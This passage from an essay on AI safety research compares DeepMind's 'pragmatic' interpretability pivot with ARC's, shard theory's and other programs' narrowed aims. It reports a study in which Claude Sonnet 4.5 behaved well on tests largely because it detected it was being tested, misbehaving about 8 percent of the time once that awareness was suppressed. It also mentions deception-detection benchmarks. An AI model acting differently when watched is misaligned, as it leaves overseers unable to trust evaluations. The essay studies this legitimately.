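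This narrows Timaeus's most ambitious hopes, but the statement about guarantees is not a change of position, because the founders of developmental interpretability had not promised a proof of safety.

"Higher confidence" is a modest goal that is hard to fail, because almost any useful discovery would raise someone's confidence a little. Resolution's founders want that confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence, which is more demanding, but they do not say how much would be enough.

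### The dispute over "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, were having a similar argument about their aims. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team would instead choose problems that mattered for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for the real goal.

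The team's main example of what had gone wrong was its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it tried to make them reproduce a network's activations more accurately while using few features at a time. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be before the features could be trusted. The researchers learned more from a practical task. They predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly did not.

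Google DeepMind's team cited a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of success. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had fallen to zero, but largely because it detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this test awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, much as Turner's team had done with "Love" and "Hate", and sparse autoencoders did no better. The vector might have contained something else that made the model misbehave, though the DeepMind team doubted this.

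Neel Nanda, who leads the team, used the same case in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, to argue that simple methods can beat complex ones. That year, the podcast host Robert Wiblin said in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

By these standards, most experiments in the four theory programs look weak. Google DeepMind's team wanted stronger justification for projects on toy models and tiny language models, because these may have quirks that larger models don't share. But the team said it would still welcome a complicated method from SLT or ambitious reverse-engineering if it verifiably worked on an important task.

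One reader replied that the most important scientific breakthroughs would have failed this kind of test. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them, and a demand for results within ten years might have led them to work on something else. The team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought that too many already did. Newton's example shows that a great theory can begin without an obvious use, but it doesn't help anyone recognize which of today's theories is like his.

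*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, called the case for the pivot "quietly broken" and criticized its reliance on a chosen measure of success. Google DeepMind's team had acknowledged this danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only a model's explicit admissions, which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) joined the dispute in January 2026, when it released its collection of tiny trained networks. It thought ambitious researchers had spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Language models can easily do the tasks ARC's tiny networks do, so a full explanation of a language model would have to cover those abilities too. ARC called its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability",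 because it wants algorithms that can use an explanation whether or not a person can read it.

ARC and Google DeepMind measured progress more similarly than these labels suggest. Both wanted a result that could show a method to be useless, and neither was satisfied with an explanation just because it sounded convincing. Google DeepMind's team asked whether a method solved a practical problem on a current model, while ARC asked whether it estimated a network's behavior as accurately as sampling did. ARC also said it focused less on understanding for its own sake than on uses such as estimating rare outputs, where partial success could have practical benefits.

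*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability, compared with at most ten on natural abstractions, one of the theory programs. Google DeepMind's team admitted that it was hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded.

### Telling a quiet retreat from sensible narrowing

Google DeepMind's team was unusually direct about whether it was just giving up, answering "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". The team named the goal it had dropped and described the disappointing results that had persuaded it, so other researchers could check its reasons. It still had to show that the new approach was better.

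ARC does not appear to have abandoned its original goal quietly. When its methods beat sampling on random networks, it could have stopped mentioning the old goal or presented success on this easier problem as success on the original one. Instead, it published trained networks that it could not explain and challenged others to explain them. It had dropped its early strategies for eliciting latent knowledge only after finding an argument against them, under its rule of rejecting any method with a plausible way to fail. It also gave a reason for its later focus on finding explanations. The case is weakest on anomaly detection, which ARC moved from the center of its plan to an optional extra without publishing any result showing that the plan could work without it.

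Shard theory best fits the description of a retreat. Turner stopped working on its central questions while they were still open, although no experiment had shown them to be unanswerable, and the later work on training methods can be understood without the theory. But Turner described the move openly and did not claim that steering vectors or gradient routing had completed the original project. In natural abstractions and developmental interpretability, the researchers published their narrower aims themselves and have continued to work on the underlying theory.

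These announcements often came late. Someone who read the shard theory essays in early 2023 had to wait until October 2024 for Turner's full account of why the theoretical work had stopped. ARC mentioned its abandoned strategies well after it had turned to heuristic explanations. In the meantime, new researchers could have chosen to work on a problem without knowing that the people who proposed it had stopped working on it.

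Public statements also show only what people choose to publish. Wentworth's yearly updates make his missed forecasts easy to find, while a researcher who never made a forecast would seem to have missed none. An aim can also become so vague that nobody can tell whether its author has given it up. Calling shard theory a "frame" risks this, because a frame can remain useful however an experiment turns out.
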